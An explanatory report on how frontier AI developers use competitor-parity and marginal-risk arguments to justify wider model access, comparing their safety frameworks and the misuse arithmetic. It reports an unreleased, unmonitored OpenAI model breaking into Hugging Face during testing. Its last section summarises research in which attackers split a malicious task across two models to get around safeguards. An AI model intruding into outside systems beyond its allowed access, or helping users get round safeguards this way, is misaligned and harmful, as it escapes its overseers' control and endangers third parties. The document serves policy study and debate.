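# Competitor parity and marginal-risk arguments for widening access to frontier AI models

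## What is the argument that a rival's model makes wider release safe?

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. Their developers have to decide who may use each one and with what restrictions, which is difficult because some of the skills that make a model useful, in biology or software security for instance, could also help someone cause serious harm. Developers who want to widen access often argue that another company's model, or one that anyone can download, can already do the same things, so releasing one more makes little difference. This is the claim of competitor parity. It is part of a wider method called marginal risk analysis, which judges a model by the harm it adds beyond what would happen anyway.

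### The stages of access

Developers typically release a new model in steps. Their own staff use it first, and they may then give access to vetted partners, such as outside researchers. General access follows, through a website or an API (an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model). Some developers also publish the model's weights, the trained numerical parameters that determine its output. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, which is called open-weight. A model can skip steps or stop at any of them. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a finer scale with seven levels. Google DeepMind's Flamingo was at one end because nobody outside the company could use it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was in the middle. EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX was at the other end because EleutherAI released its weights,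 data and code without restrictions on use.

Every step up this scale is an expansion decision, which lets more people use a model or lets them use it with fewer restrictions. Each step needs its own justification because each creates new risks, and this is true even of internal use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), one of the first published safety frameworks (a developer's policy on which capabilities require which protections), separates "deployment risks", which include misuse by a malicious or compromised employee, from "containment risks", which come from possessing a powerful model at all: a thief could steal it, or it could escape during internal use. Vetted access adds a small number of known people and gives the developer time to observe problems before expanding further. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce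 Department, described this benefit of staged release in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

General access lets strangers use the model, but the developer can still monitor their use, block some of them or withdraw the model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that once weights are published, nobody can revoke downloaded copies, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. A developer that claims parity therefore has to show that the rival's model matches its own in access as well as capability. If a rival offers an equally capable model only through a monitored service, that does little to justify publishing weights.

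### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Absolute risk is the total expected harm, from one model or from all models together. Older safety-critical industries often set limits in these terms. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, an example that Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Marginal risk is a difference:

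marginal risk = expected harm after the release − expected harm in the baseline situation

The baseline is the situation the assessor chooses to measure against. Both terms in the comparison are amounts of harm, and the result should be too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates why a percentage is inadequate with the example that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

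Developers rely on marginal risk largely because they can measure something like it. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, and the evidence about them is thin, so hardly anyone can put a credible absolute number on a model's risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) of the Centre for the Governance of AI point out in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that comparisons are easier. A researcher can set two groups the same task, give one the model and the other only a search engine, and measure the difference in results, which is the model's uplift. This approach suits dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, but not dangers that AI itself would create, such as a system that escapes human control, because they have no earlier level of risk to compare against.

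Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use.

| Baseline | What the assessor compares the new model with | What a finding of "little added risk" means |
|---|---|---|
| Human performance | People doing the same task | The model does the dangerous task no better than people do |
| An earlier date | The tools and models of, say, 2023 | The model offers little that people lacked at that date |
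| The developer's previous model | The version already on offer | The upgrade changes little, however dangerous the old version was |
| A rival's model | A model from another developer | Someone else already offers about the same help |

Marginal risk also depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, calls a baseline "pre-AI" if it leaves out modern AI systems and "post-AI" if it includes the most dangerous models already available. In an invented example, a certain kind of attack would kill 10 people a year on average without modern AI, kills 30 now that several capable models are on the market, and will kill 31 once one more developer releases its own. The absolute risk is then 31 deaths a year. The new model's marginal risk is 21 against the pre-AI baseline and 1 against the post-AI baseline, and both calculations are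 correct. The post-AI figure also depends on the order of release. If the same developer had released the same model before its rivals, most of the rise from 10 to 30 might have counted against it.

Readers of a safety report cannot interpret a claim about marginal risk without knowing its baseline, which developers often do not make clear. The 2025 paper found that developers' policies were inconsistent in specifying which of the two baselines they used. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues still found all four baselines in the table in use across the industry, and no baseline common to all developers.

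### The argument, step by step

Written out in the voice of a developer, the parity argument runs as follows.

1. A comparable model is already available. Another developer offers it, or has published its weights.
2. People who would misuse our model would use that one instead if they could not use ours.
3. So releasing our model, or loosening its safeguards (the classifiers, access checks and monitoring that guard against misuse), adds little harm.
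4. Only added harm should count when we decide.

Conclusion: the risk gives us no reason to hold back.

Premise 1 depends on how far rivals and open-weight models trail the leaders in the abilities that matter, and on what a developer can find out about a model that it did not build and whose protections it can see only from outside. Premise 2 holds only if would-be attackers know that the other model exists and can switch to it easily.

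Step 3 does not follow from the first two premises alone, because it also assumes that all the harm comes from people who choose between models. Some harm comes from ordinary users and the model's own mistakes, such as bad health advice, and a second careless model adds to that harm by reaching more people. The conditions under which an equally capable rival leaves total risk unchanged therefore differ from risk to risk.

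Premise 4 is a value judgement that measurement cannot settle. An online forum post titled *Marginal risk is BS* objects that counting only marginal risk makes little difference. With three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share is, on a naive calculation, only three to ten times smaller than the total, and if the total is intolerable, a tenth of it may be too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies also count the systems they expect rivals to build, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The strength of the premise therefore depends on what happens to total risk when every developer adopts it. Useful evidence comes from how courts and regulators outside AI have responded to people who defended a harmful product by saying it was available elsewhere.

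### Where the method came from

Marginal-risk analysis entered AI policy through a dispute in 2023 and 2024 over open-weight models. The method is still used, but findings about how dangerous models such as Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion were do not apply to current models, which are far more capable.

In December 2023 Bommasani and colleagues, most of them at Stanford and Princeton, criticised studies of open models for not assessing how much these models increase risk compared with closed models or older technologies such as search engines. Several studies had reported that language models could supply dangerous information about biological weapons, but did not acknowledge that Wikipedia and the US National Academies offered the same information. An article for Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, called one MIT study a cautionary tale because it lacked such a comparison.

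Kapoor and colleagues turned the complaint into a procedure in February 2024. They borrowed from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An assessor takes one kind of misuse at a time and goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat: who would do what, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
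3. Describe the existing defences, from spam filters to criminal law.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add to that risk, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition, including with the help of the models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two cases themselves and reached opposite answers. They judged the added risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new models too, with better access to the systems under attack. They judged the added risk from sexual images of real people made without consent to be considerable, because anyone could adapt an open image model to depict a specific person,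 non-experts could then use it, and defending against this looked hard. The procedure can therefore count against open models. They did not regard it as a complete framework for release decisions, because it has no way of weighing benefits against risks and does not account for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

The US government took up the idea quickly. An executive order of October 2023 had asked the Commerce Department for a report on widely available weights. NTIA, an agency within the department, collected 332 public comments, many of which urged it to focus on marginal risk, including those from Meta, Microsoft, Mozilla and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In its report of 30 July 2024, NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater for open-weight models than for closed ones, and greater than the risk from smaller AI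 models and from non-AI technology such as search engines. It also had to be a risk that future open models would add to that from models already released, since a government can hardly "un-release" weights.

On that basis, the agency found the evidence insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It recommended monitoring without mandated restrictions, and asked officials to track how long open models took to match capabilities that first appeared in closed ones. NTIA also noted that its method might produce the evidence for withholding a model only after the model's release, because researchers mostly study models that are already out.

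### From search engines to rivals' models

The comparison included other AI models from the beginning, but for a narrower purpose. Kapoor and colleagues asked what open models add relative to "pre-existing technologies, closed models, or other relevant reference points", and they included closed models to find out whether openness itself made a difference. NTIA's third condition went further by comparing a new open model with earlier ones. The agency wanted to know what a government could usefully restrict, and it warned that the presence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model. A developer can make the same comparison for its own release, leave out the warning, and arrive at the parity argument.

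Anthropic anticipated this argument in its 2023 policy. The policy measured dangerous capability against search engines and textbooks, and a footnote allowed the company to relax its requirements if defences improved or dangerous information became easier to find. The footnote excluded the effects of other companies' language models to avoid a "race to the bottom".

A test group with only a search engine is no longer a realistic baseline once hundreds of millions of people have a capable chatbot. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that uplift studies usually compare a model with internet search, and suggests that a comparison with other available language models could be valuable when assessing a particular release. It also warns that using existing models as a baseline could let risk from AI as a whole grow exponentially, and calls the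 practice a "slippery slope" for open-weight releases.

There were also commercial reasons to use a baseline that moves as rivals release models. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that a baseline fixed at one date could handicap a developer whose rivals proceed with weaker safeguards, that developers might be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards, and that it ignores changes in the threat unrelated to AI. The Forum acknowledged that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk, each under the limit, compound into a large one. By October 2025, according to Williams and colleagues, at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published safety framework referred in some way to rivals' models. Anthropic was one of the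 six, and its policy of July 2026 has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

### The case in its favour

The argument has force, and Williams and colleagues, who are critical of it, grant that it is intuitively reasonable. Safeguards cost money, take time to build and get in the way of honest people. A filter strict enough to stop someone planning an attack with a pathogen will sometimes stop a vaccine researcher, and a model that refuses to look for software flaws is of no use to an engineer who wants to repair them. Society accepts these drawbacks in exchange for protection. But if an open-weight model gives the same help to anyone with suitable hardware, the attacker can download that instead. The vaccine researcher, who would rather use the better-supported commercial product, loses that help, and nobody is safer. The strict developer may even drive customers to a rival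 with weaker protections.

A closed release is not safe by default either, because users get round the safeguards on closed models. Kapoor and colleagues wanted assessors to test those safeguards before crediting them with any protection. NTIA similarly argued that rules for one class of models should not be unduly stricter than the rules for alternatives with a similar balance of benefits and risks.

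Other fields use similar reasoning. If several laboratories already work with a virus, biosecurity specialists may regard the risk from one more as fairly low, but judge a novel pathogen differently. Under the GAMAB principle in European transport regulation (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. These precedents support comparing risks, but they come from settings with close public supervision and, in transport, a stable baseline. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor has caused more deaths.

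## Which developers have written rivals' models into their safety rules, and how?

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found references to rivals' models in the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. They found none in the other seven frameworks they surveyed, those of Cohere, G42, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab and xAI.

Developers have written rivals' models into their safety rules in two ways. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote escape clauses, which set the safeguards a dangerous model would need but reserved the right to require less if a rival did without them. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon included the comparison with rivals' models in their definitions of a dangerous model. Google DeepMind has also had an escape clause, and now keeps a narrow one. A company has to choose to use an escape clause, and may have promised to announce it, whereas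 a company whose definition includes the comparison can reach the same result without anyone outside noticing.

### Anthropic from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, kept rivals' language models out of its baseline. According to Williams and colleagues, it let Anthropic loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The policy's example was a situation in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped the actor, and in which AI would help with the defence. A rival with a comparable product on the market would not have qualified. Even in an emergency, Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments.

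Version 2.0, of October 2024, had a much broader clause, which Anthropic kept through version 2.2 in May 2025. Under it, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without "equivalent" safeguards, because the extra risk would then be "small". Anthropic would also urge the US government to regulate, to bring total risk back down to an acceptable level. The rival no longer had to be a bad actor, and the danger no longer had to be imminent. The clause also covered rivals that were only "on track" to have the capability.

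This was still an exception to a strict rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic had to meet that standard unless another developer had failed to do so.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, reversed that arrangement. Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each party acts sensibly but the result is one that none of them wants. Anthropic argued that the overall risk from AI depends on many developers. If one paused to build safeguards while the others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer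 would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the outcome. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

For each dangerous capability, the new policy lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies. It also lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, but Anthropic says of these measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists are similar for the best-understood danger, which is models helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against this danger, which include filters on biological and chemical questions, and expects to meet the industry-wide standard continuously.

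The industry-wide standard and Anthropic's own plan differ greatly for AI that could automate research. The standard calls for a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. Anthropic's plan consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of its AI development, alignment tests, better internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published reports. Anthropic says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about AI this advanced.

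From October 2024, Anthropic's old policy let the company lower its safeguards because of what other developers did. Anthropic's later description of that policy as a promise to bring its models' absolute risk to an acceptable level "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same" is therefore too strong. The February 2026 change was smaller than it looks in that an exception already existed, but larger in how it changed the role of evidence about rivals. Under version 2.2, Anthropic needed evidence about a rival before it could relax its standard. Since February 2026, it has needed evidence about its rivals before a duty to delay applies at all.

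### Version 3.4 and the scenarios in its appendix

Four smaller revisions followed, the last taking effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that Anthropic's systems pose relatively less risk given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may use such an argument to justify going ahead if certain conditions are met.

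Some of the conditions apply in every case. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and for each threat the report must give the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. The company has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its own marginal contribution is small. If Anthropic determines that industry-wide absolute risk is high, and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must add four things:

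1. what it knows about how its capabilities and safeguards, current and future, compare with those of relevant competitors;
2. how those comparisons entered into its risk assessment;
3. the benefits, if any, of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier;
4. what it has done to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve a Risk Report. When marginal risk "plays a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The Trust is a separate body set up to hold Anthropic to its public mission, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

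These conditions are stricter than anything in the earlier versions, but they have gaps. Anthropic judges whether industry-wide risk is high, and if it concludes that the risk is low, none of the four additions is required. The extra approval applies to the Risk Report, but not to the risk analysis that Anthropic must publish when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports. Anthropic can therefore decide to expand access before the check meant for arguments about rivals takes place.

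Appendix A sets out what Anthropic promises to do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed, for as long as it has a significant lead |
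| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

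Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead is the parity argument in its plainest form. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it ends when Anthropic thinks a rival has caught up, even if the danger has not decreased.

Suppose four companies have highly capable models, and three of them, including Anthropic, can show that theirs are safe but the fourth cannot. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic is not in the lead and one competitor lacks strong safety measures. Anthropic might still have to copy a cheap and effective safeguard. Developers make the parity argument in this same situation, when a competitor is careless. Missing information would also keep the promises from applying, and Anthropic concedes that in many cases it will not know enough to determine whether a scenario applies.

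Since version 3.1, in April 2026, Anthropic has stated in the appendix that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the three scenarios do not cover. Anthropic (2026) explained in its log of policy changes that it had always been free to do this and was only making the point clearer.

Two details of Anthropic's policy are in tension with its comparison to rivals. First, a May 2026 revision changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a team would otherwise have to recruit, and a footnote suggests imagining a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic therefore measures this danger against a 2023 baseline, but may then use a baseline that includes rivals' current models to decide whether to go ahead anyway. Second, the policy's definition of marginal risk includes the word "unavoidably". Anthropic's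 own research and products help its rivals advance, and a developer cannot treat a risk as unavoidable if it helps to create it.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, did not compare the company with its competitors. The second version, published in April 2025, has a section on marginal risk. According to Williams and colleagues, it applies when another developer has a model with "high or critical capability", the two levels of danger that OpenAI tracks, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI could then "adjust accordingly" the safeguards it requires for its own models, because the rival's conduct would limit how much OpenAI could reduce risk.

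OpenAI requires itself to assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. Its own safeguards must still be stronger than the rival's, and it must provide evidence that they are.

OpenAI sets a minimum for safeguards that has no equivalent in the 2024 Anthropic clause or the other frameworks in the survey, but that minimum depends on how well the rival's model is protected. If the rival's model is open-weight, users can remove its protections, so almost any safeguard would be more protective. The main constraint is then the condition about overall risk, which depends on what OpenAI counts as a meaningful increase.

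Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that OpenAI had concluded that its framework, most of which dates from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capability, and during testing an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. It is unclear whether the new version of the framework will keep the competitor clause.

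Both events concerned OpenAI's own models, whereas the clause was written for cases in which a rival is careless. They still bear on how the clause would work in practice, since a company that misjudged a model in its own laboratory would have to judge a rival's from outside. Constantin estimated that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% extra computation, and OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. A competitor that skips such monitoring can use that computation for other things, which creates a temptation to use the clause.

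### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

Williams and colleagues collected the wording that these developers had in force in October 2025. Google DeepMind had already narrowed its wording on rivals by then. Its first framework, in 2024, did not mention them. In the second, from February 2025, the company wrote that whether it followed its own protocols might depend on other developers doing something similar. It deleted that line in September 2025 but kept a narrower provision. Under that provision, it may adjust a model's security level, meaning the protection against theft of the model's weights, if the model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different from other publicly available models that have weaker security".

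This is one of the more defensible forms of the argument, because a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is easier to get. The provision covers security only, so it gives Google DeepMind no reason to weaken the filters that keep its users from getting dangerous help. The argument is weaker if "publicly available" includes models offered only through a monitored service, since a thief who wants to run a model without supervision would still have a reason to steal Google's.

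Meta's February 2025 framework goes furthest in making rivals' models part of its risk thresholds. Meta sets these by whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, and a model is "critical" only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, this means that if two developers have equally dangerous models, neither model is critical, because an attacker without one could use the other. That holds even if the two models have made the attack possible. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition, so the company may not read it this literally.

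Also in February 2025, Microsoft wrote that it considers "the marginal capability uplift" of a model over other available tools and information, including "currently available open-weights models". The comparison is strongest for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them. But because Microsoft compares against what is "currently" available, each more capable open release would raise the level of danger it treats as normal. In its framework from the same month, Amazon asks whether a model offers material uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools". Williams and colleagues thought "existing tools" might include other companies' models.

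xAI had a framework by October 2025, but Williams and colleagues did not list it among the six with a competitor provision.

Since the count, Anthropic has replaced its clause and OpenAI has announced a rewrite. Of the six developers, only these two had given reasons for comparing themselves with rivals.

### The clauses side by side

In the table below, "none reported" means that Williams and colleagues describe no such term in their account of the framework.

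| Developer and date | What triggers the provision | Who decides | What the developer must publish | What floor remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause catastrophe | Anthropic, in consultation with governments | None reported | None reported |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without "equivalent" safeguards | Anthropic | None reported, though it would press for US regulation | None reported |
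| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and marginal risk helps to justify going ahead | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also the board and the Trust if marginal risk plays a major role | The four additions to the Risk Report, besides absolute risk | Safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's model has high or critical capability without "comparable" safeguards | OpenAI | The adjustment, and information showing that it is still stricter than the rival | More protection than the rival gives, and no meaningful rise in overall risk |
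| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Public models with weaker security are about as capable | Google DeepMind | None reported | Applies to security levels only |
| Meta, February 2025 | The model does not "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Meta | None reported | None reported |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Little uplift over available tools, open-weight models included | Microsoft | None reported | None reported |
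| Amazon, February 2025 | No material uplift over public research or existing tools | Amazon | None reported | None reported |

No government, auditor or other outside body has a veto in any row of the table. Even in 2023, Anthropic promised only to consult governments. Anthropic's Trust comes nearest to an outside check, but the company can amend the policy that gives the Trust this role, as long as it consults the Trust first.

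### Has any developer used its clause?

No developer appears to have announced that it was lowering its safeguards under one of these provisions. OpenAI promised to acknowledge it publicly if it ever did so, and no such acknowledgement seems to exist. As late as July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had not arisen. Outsiders can infer very little from the lack of an announcement by Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, because a company has nothing to announce if a comparison with other models keeps its own model below the threshold.

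Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers models as of 15 July, seems to use the argument more quietly. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed its treatment of both absolute and marginal risk. By his account, Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models (those pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, the risk from automated AI research as low but with less confidence than before, and biological risk as low but not negligible. It also concluded that its continued work on frontier AI passed a cost-benefit test. Mowshowitz summarized part of that case as "You should see the other guy", referring to Anthropic's points about its safeguards, its openness about risks and its support for safety legislation.

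Judging by those ratings, the decision seems to have rested mainly on absolute risk and on benefits. A company that considers the absolute risk low has little need to argue that a rival's model is just as risky. But the benefits include the good Anthropic does by being a more careful leader than another developer would be. That is an argument from competition, though it does not depend on a rival's model having the same dangerous capability.

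Appendix A may soon matter more. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That threshold appears to be the one that defines "highly capable". On 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. It now has to work out whether it is in the lead, whether its competitors are safe, or whether neither promise to delay applies.

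### Critics and defenders of Anthropic's change

The most detailed criticism of the February rewrite concerns trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objected that the company had broken promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and that the new policy's basic principle was flexibility. In August he extended the criticism to OpenAI and the other frontier developers. He expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way round it. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, but wants a much higher standard for doing so when a decision is pending.

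The dates lend this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. Under its policy at the time, crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had mitigated the risk of misalignment. The timing does not show that this caused the rewrite, and on the same day Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for its new model, as it had promised when it launched an earlier one. It has since twice reworded the automated-research threshold that decides when Appendix A applies. In the July version, constant or slowing progress does not cross the threshold, even if it is dramatically faster than it would have been without AI.

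Defenders stress what Anthropic now has to disclose. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports, unlike the status quo, give Anthropic a way to signal that it considers industry-wide risk unacceptably high even when it decides to proceed. thezvi had doubted the reports' value, but by August he admitted he had been wrong. Anthropic had voluntarily disclosed embarrassing failures, including training runs in which it mistakenly exposed models' private reasoning to grading. The new policy's promises are less firm than the old one's, but it gives outsiders more information for judging the company.

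Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the larger strategy behind the rewrite in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that adopts good practices puts pressure on others to copy them. For example, he says that when new employees tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies almost always become more interested in it. He concedes that the strategy works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. He still thinks halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, but he now wants the field to slow down and proposes legislation to slow it.

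His evidence is mostly anecdotal and concerns practices that help a company recruit. It is less clear whether the same pressure works for safeguards as expensive as OpenAI's new monitoring.

Anthropic's collective-action argument is that a developer that stops building loses its research position and its influence. That may be a good reason to keep developing models, but it is a weaker reason to let more people use them, because a company can continue its research on a model it does not sell. Restricting access does reduce the revenue that pays for research, so the two decisions are connected, but Anthropic has begun to treat them separately. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with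 the pace of development.

The pause is voluntary, and Anthropic made no promise in February that would have required it regardless of what its rivals did. The company may still make some of this restraint a rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a company roadmap of 19 October that calls for a new policy on the speed of AI research, alongside the safeguards for individual models.

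## When does an equally capable rival model leave total risk unchanged?

Even if a developer is right that a rival's model can do the same things as its own, widening access leaves total risk unchanged only under certain conditions, which differ by type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions (the system fails or behaves unexpectedly) and systemic risks, which come from widespread use across society. The parity argument is strongest for misuse, because people who misuse models can choose between them.

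### Who could already use the rival's model?

A terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon needs only one model that will give it. Williams and colleagues name three conditions that would have to hold before a rival's equally capable model made a developer's own safeguards pointless:

1. Misusers know that the rival's model can help them.
2. They can switch to it with little effort.
3. They gain nothing from using both models together.

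They call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. These ratings rest on reasoning, since there is little data about what real misusers know. An attacker may not know which model is the most dangerous and may try the most famous one. If it refuses, some attackers will try another model and others will give up. Loosening the famous model's safeguards would help those who would have given up.

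Switching between chat services is easy, but switching to an open-weight model is harder because the user may have to find suitable hardware, install the model and run it. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, distinguishes misusers by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A well-funded group with a good engineer and a year to spare could run most open-weight models, but a lone person with an old laptop might not be able to. The share of misusers who can switch therefore differs from threat to threat. Zhang finds that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated.

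An invented example shows how much that share matters. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model in an attack, and 60% of them can and do use the rival's model. Each user has a 1% chance of success, and nobody succeeds without a model. The expected number of successful attacks is 1,000 × 0.60 × 0.01 = 6. A second developer then opens an equally capable model to everyone, with no better safeguards. All 1,000 people now use a model, so the expected number rises by 67%, to 10. If 95% had already been using the rival's model, it would have risen by only 5%, from 9.5 to 10.

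Let N be the number of would-be misusers, s the share who already use the rival's model, and q each user's chance of success.

successes before = N × s × q

successes after = N × q

proportional rise = (Nq − Nsq) / Nsq = (1 − s) / s

N and q cancel out, so the developer can estimate the proportional rise without knowing how many misusers there are or how often they succeed, but it needs a good estimate of s.

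| Share already using the rival's model | Expected successes before | Expected successes after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 100% |
| 60% | 6 | 10 | 67% |
| 80% | 8 | 10 | 25% |
| 90% | 9 | 10 | 11% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 10 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 10 | 1% |

If a 5% rise were enough to break OpenAI's condition on overall risk, the company would have to show that more than 95% of would-be misusers were already using the rival's model. That may be plausible if the rival's model is open-weight, famous and easy to run, but it is much less plausible if the model is a monitored service that blocks some of its users. Williams and colleagues note that the frameworks do not explain how companies would make this assessment.

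The simple formula can overstate the rise because some people would succeed with a search engine alone. If the 400 people without a model each had a 0.2% chance, the starting figure would be 6.8 successes and the rise 47%. The 400 may also be less competent than the others, since they did not get the rival's model. If the new model gave them only a 0.25% chance each, it would add one success to the original six, a rise of 17%.

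The formula can also understate the rise because it holds the rival's safeguards fixed. If the rival improves them a month later and shuts out every misuser, the second developer's model accounts for all 10 expected successes, rather than the four it seemed to add on release day. A developer with a closed model can respond by tightening its own safeguards, but one that has released its weights cannot. It is therefore risky to justify an open-weight release by pointing to a rival's model that the rival could still restrict.

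Developers can also keep some safeguards, which can still help when a rival has none. In the 60% case, safeguards that stopped three-quarters of the newcomers would prevent three of the four added successes. In the 95% case, the same safeguards would prevent fewer than 0.4 added successes while hindering just as many honest users. The parity argument is most reasonable in this second case, and it depends on s being very high.

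A small proportional rise in risk can still mean a large amount of harm. In the 95% case, the new model adds half an expected success, which might be tolerable if a success is a phishing scam but not if it is an engineered epidemic. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, which it may be irrational to think about, with the same chance of killing a million people. He thought a nuclear engineer clearly should consider the second, and that small chances also matter when people take the same risk many times.

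### What misusers gain by combining models

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether attackers do better with two models than with one. They observed that many malicious tasks have a hard part that is harmless in itself and an easy part that is obviously malicious. A capable model with good safeguards will do the hard part because it looks harmless. A weaker model without effective safeguards will do the easy part, so the attacker never has to break through the capable model's safeguards.

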